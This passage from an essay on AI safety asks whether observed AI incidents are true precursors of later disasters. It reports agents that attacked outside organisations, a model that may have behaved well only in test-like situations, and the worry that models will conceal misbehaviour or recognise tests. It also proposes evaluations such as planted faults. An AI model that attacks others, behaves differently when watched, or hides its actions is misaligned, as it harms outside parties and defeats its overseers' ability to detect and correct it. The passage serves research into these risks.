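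Less reassuringly, the incidents may have revealed only failures that were easy to see. The agents attacked outside organisations, one of which noticed, and they left records that companies could search later. The same methods might have missed an agent that concealed what it was doing. A researcher who co-wrote a study of deceptive AI with Barak expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them more heavily on safety. This would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained.

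Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have fixed the cause, or Astra may have behaved well only in situations that resembled those tests. Researchers found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards, which suggests that any fix did not carry over reliably, but they were still able to find it before release.

AI incidents are true precursors only if a later disaster would have the same cause. After the 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant, Soviet operators received a new rule but kept the faulty control rods. AI companies could make a similar mistake if they trained models not to repeat a particular attack without finding out why the agents attacked.

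Some future observations would help to decide between the two readings.

| Observation | Evidence that the warnings are working | Evidence that they reveal only obvious failures |
|---|---|---|
| New models in unfamiliar tests | Misbehaviour remains rare | It returns in forms the company did not train against |
| Models that can't tell whether they are in a test | They behave as they do in known tests | They behave worse |
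| Faults that researchers hide in a model on purpose | Independent teams usually find them | Independent teams usually miss them |
| Serious failures in use | Smaller failures with the same cause came first | They appear without any smaller version |

A fall in reported incidents would not show which reading is right, because both predict it. One of Barak's critics wants companies to nearly eliminate failures on tasks that current models can already do before they build more capable models. But another commenter warned that a company focused on the failure rate might make the remaining failures harder to see.

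Planting faults for another team to find is probably the most informative of these tests, because the researchers who planted them know whether the team has found them. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own during training.
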